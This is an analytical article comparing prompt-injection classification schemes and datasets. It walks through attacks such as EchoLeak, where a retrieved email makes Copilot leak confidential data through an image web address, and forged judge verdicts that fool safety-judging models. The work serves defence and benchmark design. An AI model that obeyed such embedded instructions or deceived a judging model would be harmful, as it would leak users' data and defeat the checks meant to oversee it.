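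InjectLab's Multi-Agent Exploitation column covers systems like this. Judging by their names, two of its techniques, Cross-Agent Prompt Poisoning and Response Relay Exploit, could both describe the false price. Damianakis and Psounis instead treat a message from another agent as a form of delivery and classify only its wording. This avoids the overlap but requires a separate record of which model wrote the text and which one read it.

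Even a single model's output becomes context when the conversation continues, which complicates the rule about earlier and later replies. If an attacker dictates a reply in the first turn and the model complies, the second turn begins with a real statement from the assistant, so the attacker doesn't need to fake one. Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately, so their label for the second turn would not show that the attacker dictated that statement.

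The boundary between output and context matters most when a second model judges the first. Many applications use such a model to score replies or block unsafe ones. In HiddenLayer's example of Safety / Judge Model Manipulation, the attacker follows a restricted request with a forged verdict, formatted as if the judging model had already approved the request. The judge can see this verdict if it reads the user's message or if the first model repeats the verdict in a reply. HiddenLayer classifies the technique under Multi-LLM Attacks because it targets the judging model. PIAtlas leaves the target out of its taxonomy and would classify the forged verdict as Structural Spoofing.

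HiddenLayer gives no success rates for the technique, but attackers have tried something similar against a working defence. LLMail-Inject was a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant whose defences included a language model acting as a judge. Damianakis and Psounis list copying the judge's output format among the strategies that teams reported.

The same weakness affects researchers who use a model to decide whether an attack worked. If a language model performs the test JUDGE(R, O), the response R is part of its context, so text that survives in R can influence the verdict. Damianakis and Psounis faced a similar risk when they had Claude Opus 5.5 label attacks from their collection, and they instructed it to treat every text strictly as data. A string search like the one Watson and colleagues used can't be manipulated into changing its verdict this way, but it can wrongly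 count a warning that quotes an attack as a successful attack.

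## One real attack recorded under several schemes

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Designers of four schemes have classified it, so comparing their classifications shows how far they agree on one attack.

The attacker sends an email to someone who uses Copilot. The recipient doesn't have to open it. Copilot searches a user's emails and files for material relevant to each request, so it may later retrieve the attacker's email. The instructions in the email make Copilot look for confidential information and put it in the web address of an image in its reply. The user's software requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

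Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When Aim made it public that June, Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to use Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attacker needed only one email and no login. MITRE notes that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

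Willison had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. None of these conditions concerns how the attacker words the text.

### Seven fields instead of one cell

In August 2026, McHugh published a component model that describes an attack in seven fields, so an analyst doesn't have to choose one matrix cell for it. The model extends an earlier framework called HOUYI, which has only three parts: text that blends in, a separator and the malicious instruction. The table shows what each field records and how McHugh fills it in for EchoLeak.

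| Field | What it records | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The ordinary-looking material around the instruction | A malicious email |
| Delivery vector | How the text enters the system | Indirect, through email and document retrieval |
| Concealment | What hides the text from people or filters | No separate entry |
| Context-break | What makes the model treat its earlier instructions as finished | Structural separators |
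| Privilege escalation | How the attacker changes what the model is willing or able to do | Capability abuse |
| Payload | The instruction that serves the attacker's aim | Extracting secrets |
| Return channel | How the results reach the attacker | A web request for an image |

McHugh's table combines the carrier, concealment and context-break in one column, so putting the separators under context-break is an interpretation. McHugh notes separately that the email persists in the mailbox.

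The carrier has to look normal to a person and be relevant enough for the system to retrieve. If a job candidate hides a line in a CV, the CV is the carrier and the invisible text is the concealment. Any field that doesn't apply can stay empty. A direct jailbreak may need only a payload and a way past the model's refusals, while an indirect attack on an agent usually needs a delivery vector, a carrier, a payload and a return channel.

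McHugh divides privilege escalation into two types because writers have used the phrase for two things. In *alignment bypass*, the attacker defeats the model's refusal training or the limits in its system prompt. In *capability abuse*, the attacker makes an agent misuse permissions it already has, and there may be no refusal to defeat. EchoLeak is mainly capability abuse, since Copilot already had access to the information. The distinction matters for defence because training a model to refuse more harmful requests does little against an attack that asks for ordinary work, while restricting what the agent can read or send still helps.

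An analyst can also record both types, or neither. If an assistant's system prompt tells it to ignore instructions in emails and it obeys one anyway, the attack has arguably bypassed a limit as well as misused a permission.

### Five classifications of the same email

The middle column below gives the classifications that the schemes' designers published. The right-hand column gives inferences that the designers haven't endorsed, based on each scheme's categories and rules.

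| Scheme | Published classification | Inferred classification or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| InjectLab | None | Indirect Context Injection, perhaps with Redirected Intent |
| ATLAS | MITRE: 12 steps under 8 tactics, including a Triggered prompt injection | Indirect instead of Triggered; an added Privilege Escalation step |
| Promptware kill chain | Brodt and colleagues: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Persistence, Actions on Objective | The same stages without Privilege Escalation |
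| PIAtlas | Damianakis and Psounis: Instruction Manipulation (F1) and Social Engineering (F4) | Output Coercion (F6) as well, if the email dictated the reply's format |
| Component model | McHugh: indirect delivery, capability abuse, extraction of secrets, an image request | An entry under concealment for the email's businesslike wording |

InjectLab came out before EchoLeak was disclosed. Howard describes its tactics as objectives, so an analyst might choose EchoLeak's column by what the attacker wanted, but the matrix's entries for leaks cover system prompts, memories and configuration, and don't mention a user's emails or files. Indirect Context Injection is a safer choice, though a reader who saw that label in a report would learn only how the text arrived, not that any data had left the company.

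MITRE's version describes the attack sequence in the most detail. In three preparatory steps, the attacker writes the prompt, puts it in an email that Copilot is likely to retrieve, and sets up a server to receive the data. The attacker then sends the email, which is disguised as business text and enters the collection that Copilot searches. The injection takes effect when the recipient uses Copilot. Copilot then gathers confidential information and produces a reply that hides where its instructions came from. Two more steps describe how the data gets out. The last step, under Impact, is the harm a company would suffer if someone used the attack for real, so an analyst recording only what the researchers did would list eleven steps.

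This level of detail shows defenders several places to intervene, although they are unlikely to see the three preparatory steps. The kill chain makes incidents easier to compare, but it uses a single stage for both finding the data and sending it out.

PIAtlas is the only one of the five schemes that shows how the attacker tried to persuade the model. Damianakis and Psounis found a directive written as routine business and a pretext for following it. Those two labels would be the same if the email had only asked for a badly written summary. They leave out the retrieval, the stolen data and the image request, so they cover none of the three parts of Willison's trifecta.

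### Where careful analysts could differ

The clearest disagreement concerns privilege escalation. MITRE lists no such step for EchoLeak. Brodt and colleagues do, and they define this stage as jailbreaking. But their entry refers to Copilot automatically mixing retrieved material into its context, which explains how the email ended up beside confidential documents and doesn't involve overcoming a refusal. A strict reading of their definition therefore leaves EchoLeak with three stages instead of four. McHugh's classification is easier to defend because capability abuse doesn't require overcoming a refusal.

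MITRE also labels similar injections differently across its case studies. In ZombieAgent, a demonstration against ChatGPT by the security company Radware, a malicious email sat in an inbox until the user asked for routine help with their email. MITRE labels that injection Indirect, but labels the one in EchoLeak Triggered. Both attacks depended on a later request from the user, so either label is defensible.

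A case involving calendar invitations suggests how to distinguish Indirect from Triggered. MITRE uses Indirect for the moment when Google's Gemini reads a malicious invitation, and Triggered for a later reply from the user that sets off the invitation's instructions. EchoLeak needed no second event after Copilot retrieved the email, so by this usage it would be Indirect. A search of ATLAS for cases labeled Indirect would currently find ZombieAgent but miss EchoLeak.

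MITRE also gives ZombieAgent a Privilege Escalation step, because the attacker used ChatGPT's connections to the victim's accounts. EchoLeak has no such step, although it exploited Copilot's access to the victim's data in much the same way and its attacker gained much the same thing. The reason may be that ChatGPT called separate tools, while Copilot retrieved the data as part of its normal search.

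The schemes also differ in how they describe the email's text. McHugh lists structural separators, but Damianakis and Psounis don't give the email their Structural Spoofing label. They could both be right, because Structural Spoofing requires text that imitates a trusted part of the conversation, and separators that merely divide an email into sections wouldn't qualify. McHugh's short entry doesn't show which kind the email used.

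MITRE files the businesslike phrasing under LLM Prompt Obfuscation, while Damianakis and Psounis treat it as a way of giving the instruction and reserve Obfuscation for text that is no longer in plain form. The classification is hard to settle because PIAtlas also lists rewording as a form of Obfuscation. An analyst would have to decide whether the attacker had disguised a command or written a polite one.

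In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's assistant that also leaked data through images, Damianakis and Psounis labeled the required format Output Coercion. They didn't apply that label to EchoLeak, although its reply also had to contain an image. The labels may differ because of how strictly each text specified the format, but an analyst can check this only by reading the full email.

Most of these disputes come from the definitions, so more facts about EchoLeak would settle only a few of them.

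### A record that feeds the matrix

A record of fields keeps information that a single cell omits. An analyst with McHugh's record can work out that the incident belongs in InjectLab's Indirect Context Injection cell, but can't work out from that cell alone how the data got out. This suggests storing the fields and deriving the cells from them.

McHugh recommends something similar. The model is meant to fit into STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats, and to use ATLAS's names for tactics and techniques. McHugh's precedent is NIST's Phish Scale, which gives companies a consistent way to describe phishing emails. McHugh leaves a full conversion to ATLAS for future work but has published one for the promptware kill chain.

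Applying the conversion to EchoLeak takes some judgment. The delivery vector corresponds to Initial Access, capability abuse to Privilege Escalation, the mailbox to Persistence, and the payload and return channel to Actions on Objective. Those are the four stages that Brodt and colleagues published. However, McHugh also lists web requests under Command and Control, along with payloads that fetch new instructions. EchoLeak made a web request but did not fetch new instructions. A program that marked a stage whenever it found one matching field would wrongly add Command and Control as a fifth stage, because Brodt and colleagues require that stage to include a way to send the system new instructions.

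Replacing the matrix altogether would also make it harder to see what a team has and hasn't covered. McHugh's sample record names two delivery vectors, five kinds of persistence, four values for privilege escalation, six classes of payload and seven return channels. Even with one payload per attack, and ignoring the other fields, that makes

2 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 1,680

combinations. Many would make little sense, but nobody could use a table of that size to plan a week of testing. McHugh sees combinations that nobody has yet observed as ideas for tests. A program can search for them, while a matrix gives people a short list they can read and discuss.

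The record has no separate field for persuasion, so the pretext in EchoLeak's email would have to go under privilege escalation or be treated as part of the carrier. A company building a filter would want to add PIAtlas's labels. McHugh also advises recording a range of success rates instead of a yes or no.

### Whether analysts can label intent

McHugh wants labels to follow the attacker's goal rather than the wording, because a model can turn many different sentences into the same action. Three requests for a customer's account record might share hardly any words and still lead to the same database query, and an analyst who labeled the wording could count them as three techniques. McHugh therefore separates the *intent* (the tool or effect the attacker is aiming for) from the *surface* (the words used) and the *compiled effect* (what the product actually does).

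HiddenLayer takes the opposite view in APE, where objectives come second because analysts can only infer them. Damianakis and Psounis similarly designed their tests so that an annotator can apply them "without guessing the attacker's intent".

Much of this disagreement goes away if analysts distinguish an attacker's immediate request from the reason behind it. McHugh's example is a malware prototype uploaded anonymously in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. It instructed AI models to report that the file was harmless. The security company Check Point found that the instruction failed on every model it tested, so there was no compiled effect to record. The text still states the intent, but it is unclear whether the author was a criminal preparing an attack or somebody experimenting, so HiddenLayer's caution applies. EchoLeak's email likewise asked for secrets,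 but researchers looking for flaws wrote it.

As evidence that labels help, McHugh cites a study by Giarrusso and colleagues in which GPT-5 detected 78.0% of jailbreaks when its prompt included a taxonomy, up from 65.9% without one. McHugh acknowledges that this doesn't validate the seven fields. The study supports labelling intent even less, because its taxonomy groups jailbreaks by how they work, which is closer to HiddenLayer's approach.

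Even immediate requests can be hard to count. McHugh asks analysts to list every distinct objective in order, and expects them to disagree about where one ends and the next begins. For EchoLeak, one analyst might write only "extract secrets", while another might follow MITRE and list finding the data, hiding the source of the instructions and sending the data out. McHugh treats two attacks as the same technique only if their ordered objectives and several other fields match, so the two records of this email would count as different techniques.

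## What sorting thousands of attacks has shown

EchoLeak is a single attack. To learn how often attackers combine categories, or whether researchers test the categories attackers use, we need many attacks labeled under one scheme. Damianakis and Psounis did this labeling for PIAtlas, whose six classes describe how the attacker built the text.

### Twenty datasets in one collection

They looked for public datasets of prompt injections released between January 2022 and May 2026, and kept those that labeled their attacks in some way and had a licence allowing redistribution. Twenty qualified, and none used a standard set of categories. Some recorded only whether a text was an attack, while others had free-form names for techniques.

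Almost half of the 868,374 records in the datasets were exact copies of others. Damianakis and Psounis released the remaining 444,498 distinct attack instructions as PICorpus. The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because 94% of its entries come from the email competition LLMail-Inject, a 2024 capture-the-flag contest, and Lakera's Gandalf games, in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Some entries aren't attacks. In the two competitions with recorded results, only 2.2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective.

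Many texts also differ only in what the attacker requests. Where possible, Damianakis and Psounis replaced the request with a placeholder and kept the reusable wording, which they call a template. This produced 63,529 templates, of which they labelled 8,663 in two groups. The *curated* group contains all 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test attacks. The *adaptive* group is a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest where entrants could revise their attacks against a working defence.

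### Who agreed with whom

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the templates. For each one, it had to list which of PIAtlas's 34 techniques were present and quote the words that showed each technique. More than 99.5% of the quotes appear word for word in the templates, so the labels are easy to check, although a label can still be wrong when its quote is accurate.

Damianakis and Psounis measured agreement with a score called micro-F1. Suppose two analysts label the same texts. Let a be the number of labels they both assigned, b the number only the first assigned, and c the number only the second assigned, all added up over every text. Then

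micro-F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

If the analysts share three labels and one of them adds a fourth, the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. Identical labels score 1.

| | Two runs of the model (64 templates) | Model and first author (300 templates) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 for classes | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Micro-F1 for techniques | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Templates with identical classes | 94% | 87% |
| Templates with identical techniques | 83% | 56% |

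The class scores look high partly because one class appears in nearly every template. Someone who labeled all 300 templates "Instruction Manipulation" without reading them would score about 0.55 against the author's labels. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was also high, between 0.90 and 0.97 for each of the six classes.

The larger problem is that the only human labeler was Damianakis, who helped devise the taxonomy. Damianakis labeled the 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or where each template came from, but the figures still don't show that an outside analyst would choose the same labels, or that the classes are the right ones. If a rule is flawed, Damianakis and the model can both make the same mistake by following it. Agreement between two runs of one model is even weaker evidence, because a model can repeat its own errors.

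In the study of targets and defence layers by Iyer and colleagues, two people classified the same 115 attacks and chose the same cell of the matrix 86% of the time. A second language model reclassified 200 attacks and chose the same cell as the first model for 80.5% of them. These percentages aren't directly comparable with micro-F1, because each attack in that matrix has only one cell, but they are a reason to expect lower agreement on PIAtlas from people who didn't write it. Damianakis and Psounis have published every label and quote, so other researchers can test this.

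When Claude and Damianakis disagreed, Claude usually assigned the extra label. For example, Claude found Obfuscation in 110 of the 300 templates, and Damianakis found it in 100. Damianakis and Psounis used such differences to estimate how far the totals for each class might be off, and no total moved by more than 7.3 percentage points. Totals for individual techniques are less certain, because Claude and Damianakis listed exactly the same techniques for little more than half of the templates.

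### How often attacks combine categories

The median curated template has two classes and three techniques. Only 38.3% have a single class, 77% have one or two, and none has more than five. Some classes rarely occur alone. Only four of the 252 templates with Obfuscation have no other class, as do only three of the 391 with Output Coercion.

PIAtlas's rules create part of this overlap. They count a plain command as Instruction Manipulation, so 99.2% of the curated templates have that class. A template with two classes is usually a command plus one other device.

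Agent Security Bench (ASB), by contrast, raises the share of templates with only one class. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wordings with 400 tool names, and about 1,200 of these are classed only as Instruction Manipulation. Among templates from other sources, about 22% have a single class.

Another study, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), found similar overlap under a scheme without a class for plain commands. The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva, a model trained on Italian and English, and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into seven families of jailbreak. One conversation could belong to several families. The family totals add up to 2,296 labels, or about 1.7 per conversation, even though 110 conversations used no technique. In attacks that combined techniques, the two most common were role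 play, with 331 uses, and telling the model to disregard its instructions, with 244. These correspond roughly to role override and instruction override.

A matrix that puts each attack in one cell would therefore lose information about most attacks. It would lose the most about the competition entries, because only 4% of them have a single class and 77% have at least three.

Disclosed incidents are simpler. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 of them from 2024 to 2026 and assigned no more than three classes to any of them. In August 2024, for example, the security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak data. The text phrased what the attacker wanted as a rule (Instruction Manipulation) and imitated a system error (Structural Spoofing).

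| Class | Incidents that used it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 13 |
| Structural Spoofing | 5 |
| Social Engineering | 2 |
| Scenario Framing | 2 |
| Output Coercion | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 |

These counts leave out published variants of the attacks. Four of the incidents used only Instruction Manipulation.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each class is among criminals. Security researchers disclosed these incidents, usually to prove that a product had a flaw, and they had no reason to add a persona or a disguise once a plain instruction had worked. The set is also small and consists mostly of attacks on systems with tools. Still, it suggests that the median of two classes isn't limited to benchmarks.

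### Grouping attacks without labels

If construction leaves a recognisable trace in the text, a program should be able to group attacks by construction without seeing any labels. Damianakis and Psounis tested this with *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent texts so that a program can compare them. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's subject, so the researchers instructed one embedding model to "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." A standard clustering program then divided the 4,663 curated templates into 33 groups, one for each technique in their labels.

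They compared these groups with the PIAtlas labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, MI, measures how much one learns about a template's labels from knowing its group. Some of that would arise by chance, so the adjusted score subtracts it:

AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

Here E is the mutual information expected from random groups of the same sizes, and H is the average amount of information in the two groupings. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

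| Method of grouping | AMI, all templates | AMI without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| The same model without the instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| A second embedding model | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The benchmark each template came from | 0.40 | 0.32 |

A score of 0.51 is about halfway between chance and a perfect match, but it doesn't mean that the program grouped 51% of the templates correctly. The labels form 631 combinations, with about seven templates each, and two templates that differ in a single technique belong to different combinations. The program made only 33 groups, so it could not have scored perfectly.

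The result is less impressive when compared with the last row of the table. Sorting the templates by benchmark, without reading their text, scores 0.40 because each benchmark reuses a few techniques. With ASB excluded, the best embeddings beat this baseline by only 0.05.

Two templates with identical techniques landed in the same group 48% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.2% of the time if they came from different ones. For two templates picked at random, the figure was about 5%. The groups therefore reflect how templates are constructed within a benchmark, but differences in writing style separate templates from different benchmarks. A security team couldn't yet classify an unfamiliar attack by its nearest neighbours in PICorpus, because they would probably be texts in a similar style.

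### The comparison of 44 schemes

Damianakis and Psounis checked their six classes against 44 earlier schemes published from 2022 to September 2026. Those schemes contain 1,488 categories, of which 779 match one of the six classes. The other 709, nearly half, describe goals, delivery, stages of an attack, the access it requires and similar matters rather than the language of the attack.

The proportion of categories that describe an attack's wording varies widely between schemes. All nine categories in the Gandalf scheme describe how a player built the prompt, while most of NIST's describe goals, capabilities or stages. Schemes that classify wording also divide it differently. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, listed 29 techniques, and the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark has five. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks into a single category called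 "manual template".

Classifications can use the same term for different things. Giarrusso and colleagues call one of their seven families Data Poisoning, but it covers false facts and gradual escalation within a conversation, not poisoned training data.

Damianakis and Psounis examined 29 of the schemes in more detail and found that only eight, including MITRE's ATLAS, have a category for Structural Spoofing. NIST's and OWASP's schemes do not. Three-quarters of the labeled LLMail-Inject templates imitate a trusted part of the conversation, the most common device in that competition after the instruction itself. An analyst using NIST's or OWASP's scheme would have no specific place to record it.

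The names of individual attacks are just as inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers and merged spellings and aliases to get 2,521 distinct attacks. GCG, an attack in which a program searches for meaningless strings that make a model comply, had 29 names across 376 papers. Iyer and colleagues do classify this attack as PIAtlas usually does, under obfuscation.

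### A taxonomy in the detector's instructions

One use of a taxonomy is to give it to a model that looks for attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 on 91 conversations from their student exercise. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign", once with the taxonomy in its instructions and once without.

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
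| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

These counts produce the rise from 65.9% to 78.0% that McHugh cites. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy had made no difference.

The cause of the gain is less clear. All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A long description of attackers' tricks may simply have made GPT-5 more suspicious, and the test included no innocent conversations that would have revealed this. Giarrusso and colleagues also compared using the taxonomy only with using no taxonomy, so a different set of categories, or a general warning about jailbreaks, might have worked as well.

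In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques in each conversation. With the taxonomy, it named on average 26% of the families the researchers had recorded, compared with 22% without it. A company could use such a detector to flag conversations for review, but not to count attacks by category.

With PIAtlas, by contrast, Claude found at least 92% of the cases that Damianakis had identified in each class. But this doesn't show that PIAtlas is easier to apply, because the two tests used different models and GPT-5 had a harder task. It had to read a whole conversation without the final reply and say which techniques were likely to make the assistant comply.

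### What the benchmarks leave out

Labels also show which kinds of attack a benchmark contains, and so how much a reader can conclude from a good score on it. The table gives the percentage of templates with each PIAtlas class in four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for AI agents. The last two rows give the totals for all 13 benchmarks and for the competition.

| Source | Templates | Instruction Manipulation | Structural Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social Engineering | Scenario Framing | Output Coercion |
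|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

The four agent benchmarks each cover two to four of the six classes, counting a class as covered when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. None has a template that uses Scenario Framing, the class that contains most role overrides. Good scores on all four are therefore no evidence that a defence resists an attacker who gives the agent a new identity.

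Other benchmarks do include such attacks. Scenario Framing appears in 51% of the templates in BrowseSafe, a benchmark for AI agents in web browsers. Only two of the 13 sources cover all six classes with injections, and both are small, with 154 and 20 templates. Agent-SafetyBench covers all six only through 20 templates that are jailbreaks under PIAtlas's definitions, and its four injections are plain instructions.

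The last two rows show that contestants in LLMail-Inject used Obfuscation, Structural Spoofing and Social Engineering far more often than the benchmarks do, and Scenario Framing less often. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence turn to methods that the benchmarks underrepresent. All of these differences remain after they correct for labelling errors.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one competition with one kind of task. The assistant's defences included classifiers that look for suspicious text, which gave contestants a reason to disguise their attacks. A system with other defences might encourage other methods. The sample also over-represents entries that got the assistant to use its email tool. Contestants submitted many near-copies of their own attacks, so a few persistent teams could have shifted the totals. Above all, only 1.4% of the distinct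 entries achieved their objective, so frequent use of a method isn't evidence that it succeeds.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish its own row of this table. They also recommend including several distinct templates for each class and a set of attacks that people have adapted to a working defence.

### A second matrix, a different figure

Iyer and colleagues also measured the same problem, using a matrix of four targets and six techniques. They compared the matrix with HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful replies, and with InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

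Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, all for getting past a model's safety training. The other two are for indirect injections that hijack an agent's tools or steal information. Three more benchmarks that test for harmful replies added no cells.

HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but Iyer and colleagues' table puts those two in the same two cells, even though they write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. PIAtlas shows that the agent benchmarks differ, since AgentDojo relies heavily on Social Engineering and InjecAgent doesn't use it. Whether a second benchmark adds anything therefore depends on the matrix used to compare them.

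The matrix's cell for stealing information through indirect injection contains none of the taxonomy's 507 entries, although both agent benchmarks test such attacks and EchoLeak was one. Iyer and colleagues call the cell a gap in the papers they collected. Another likely reason is that they count an attack as hijacking if the model has to take an action, and an injection that steals data often makes an agent use a tool. An analyst who looked only at entry counts might wrongly conclude that nobody attacks this way.

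The 25% figure depends on how coverage is measured. The cells that the same benchmarks cover contain about 80% of the 507 entries, because researchers have written mostly about the kinds of attack that the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that a kind of attack with few entries may be neglected rather than harmless. Denial of service, which none of the benchmarks tests, is a good example.

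But counting cells gives each one equal weight, which is no more neutral. One column is for attacks on a model's internals, and several of these need access that a chat user doesn't have. A matrix of language attacks could reasonably omit this column, and without it the benchmarks cover six of 20 cells, or 30%. If the two cells that HarmBench covers only in part don't count as covered, the figure falls to 20%.

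### Why coverage is a poor score

MITRE faced this problem with ATT&CK long before anyone built a matrix for language attacks. Strom and colleagues warn that "coverage of every ATT&CK technique is unrealistic" and that the matrix isn't a checklist. One reason is that a technique can have many procedures, and nobody can list them all in advance. For instance, a company that records every use of the Windows command ipconfig still hasn't covered the technique of discovering network settings, because an intruder can get the same details through PowerShell.

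Companies have used coverage as a score anyway. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. To find out what such a score means, the researchers examined the detection rules of three commercial products as of October 2022.

Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the rules that vendors rated as low or medium risk, coverage fell to about 25%. About a tenth of the covered techniques had only one rule. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any product, often for good reasons. Rules for some of them would set off too many false alarms, and others take place outside the machines that the product monitors.

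Virkud and colleagues then looked at 37 specific threats, such as particular malicious programs, that were named in at least two sets of rules. Vendors often assigned different techniques to the same threat, and the researchers considered the choices equally valid. Two products can therefore detect the same attack but report coverage of different cells, or report coverage of the same cell but detect different attacks.

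Language attacks make both problems worse. An attacker can always reword a text, so the number of procedures behind a technique is practically unlimited. ATT&CK's techniques have had years of revision, while the categories for language attacks still differ from one scheme to the next.

The agent benchmarks show that a filled cell can reflect very little testing. AgentDyn covers Obfuscation by the 5% rule, but with only one of its 11 templates. A defence could pass that test and fail against any other disguise. Strom and colleagues ask anyone who maps their defences to ATT&CK to be able to explain which procedures those defences cover. For a language attack, that would mean stating how many distinct texts a tester tried in each category, how often each one worked, and against which version of the system.
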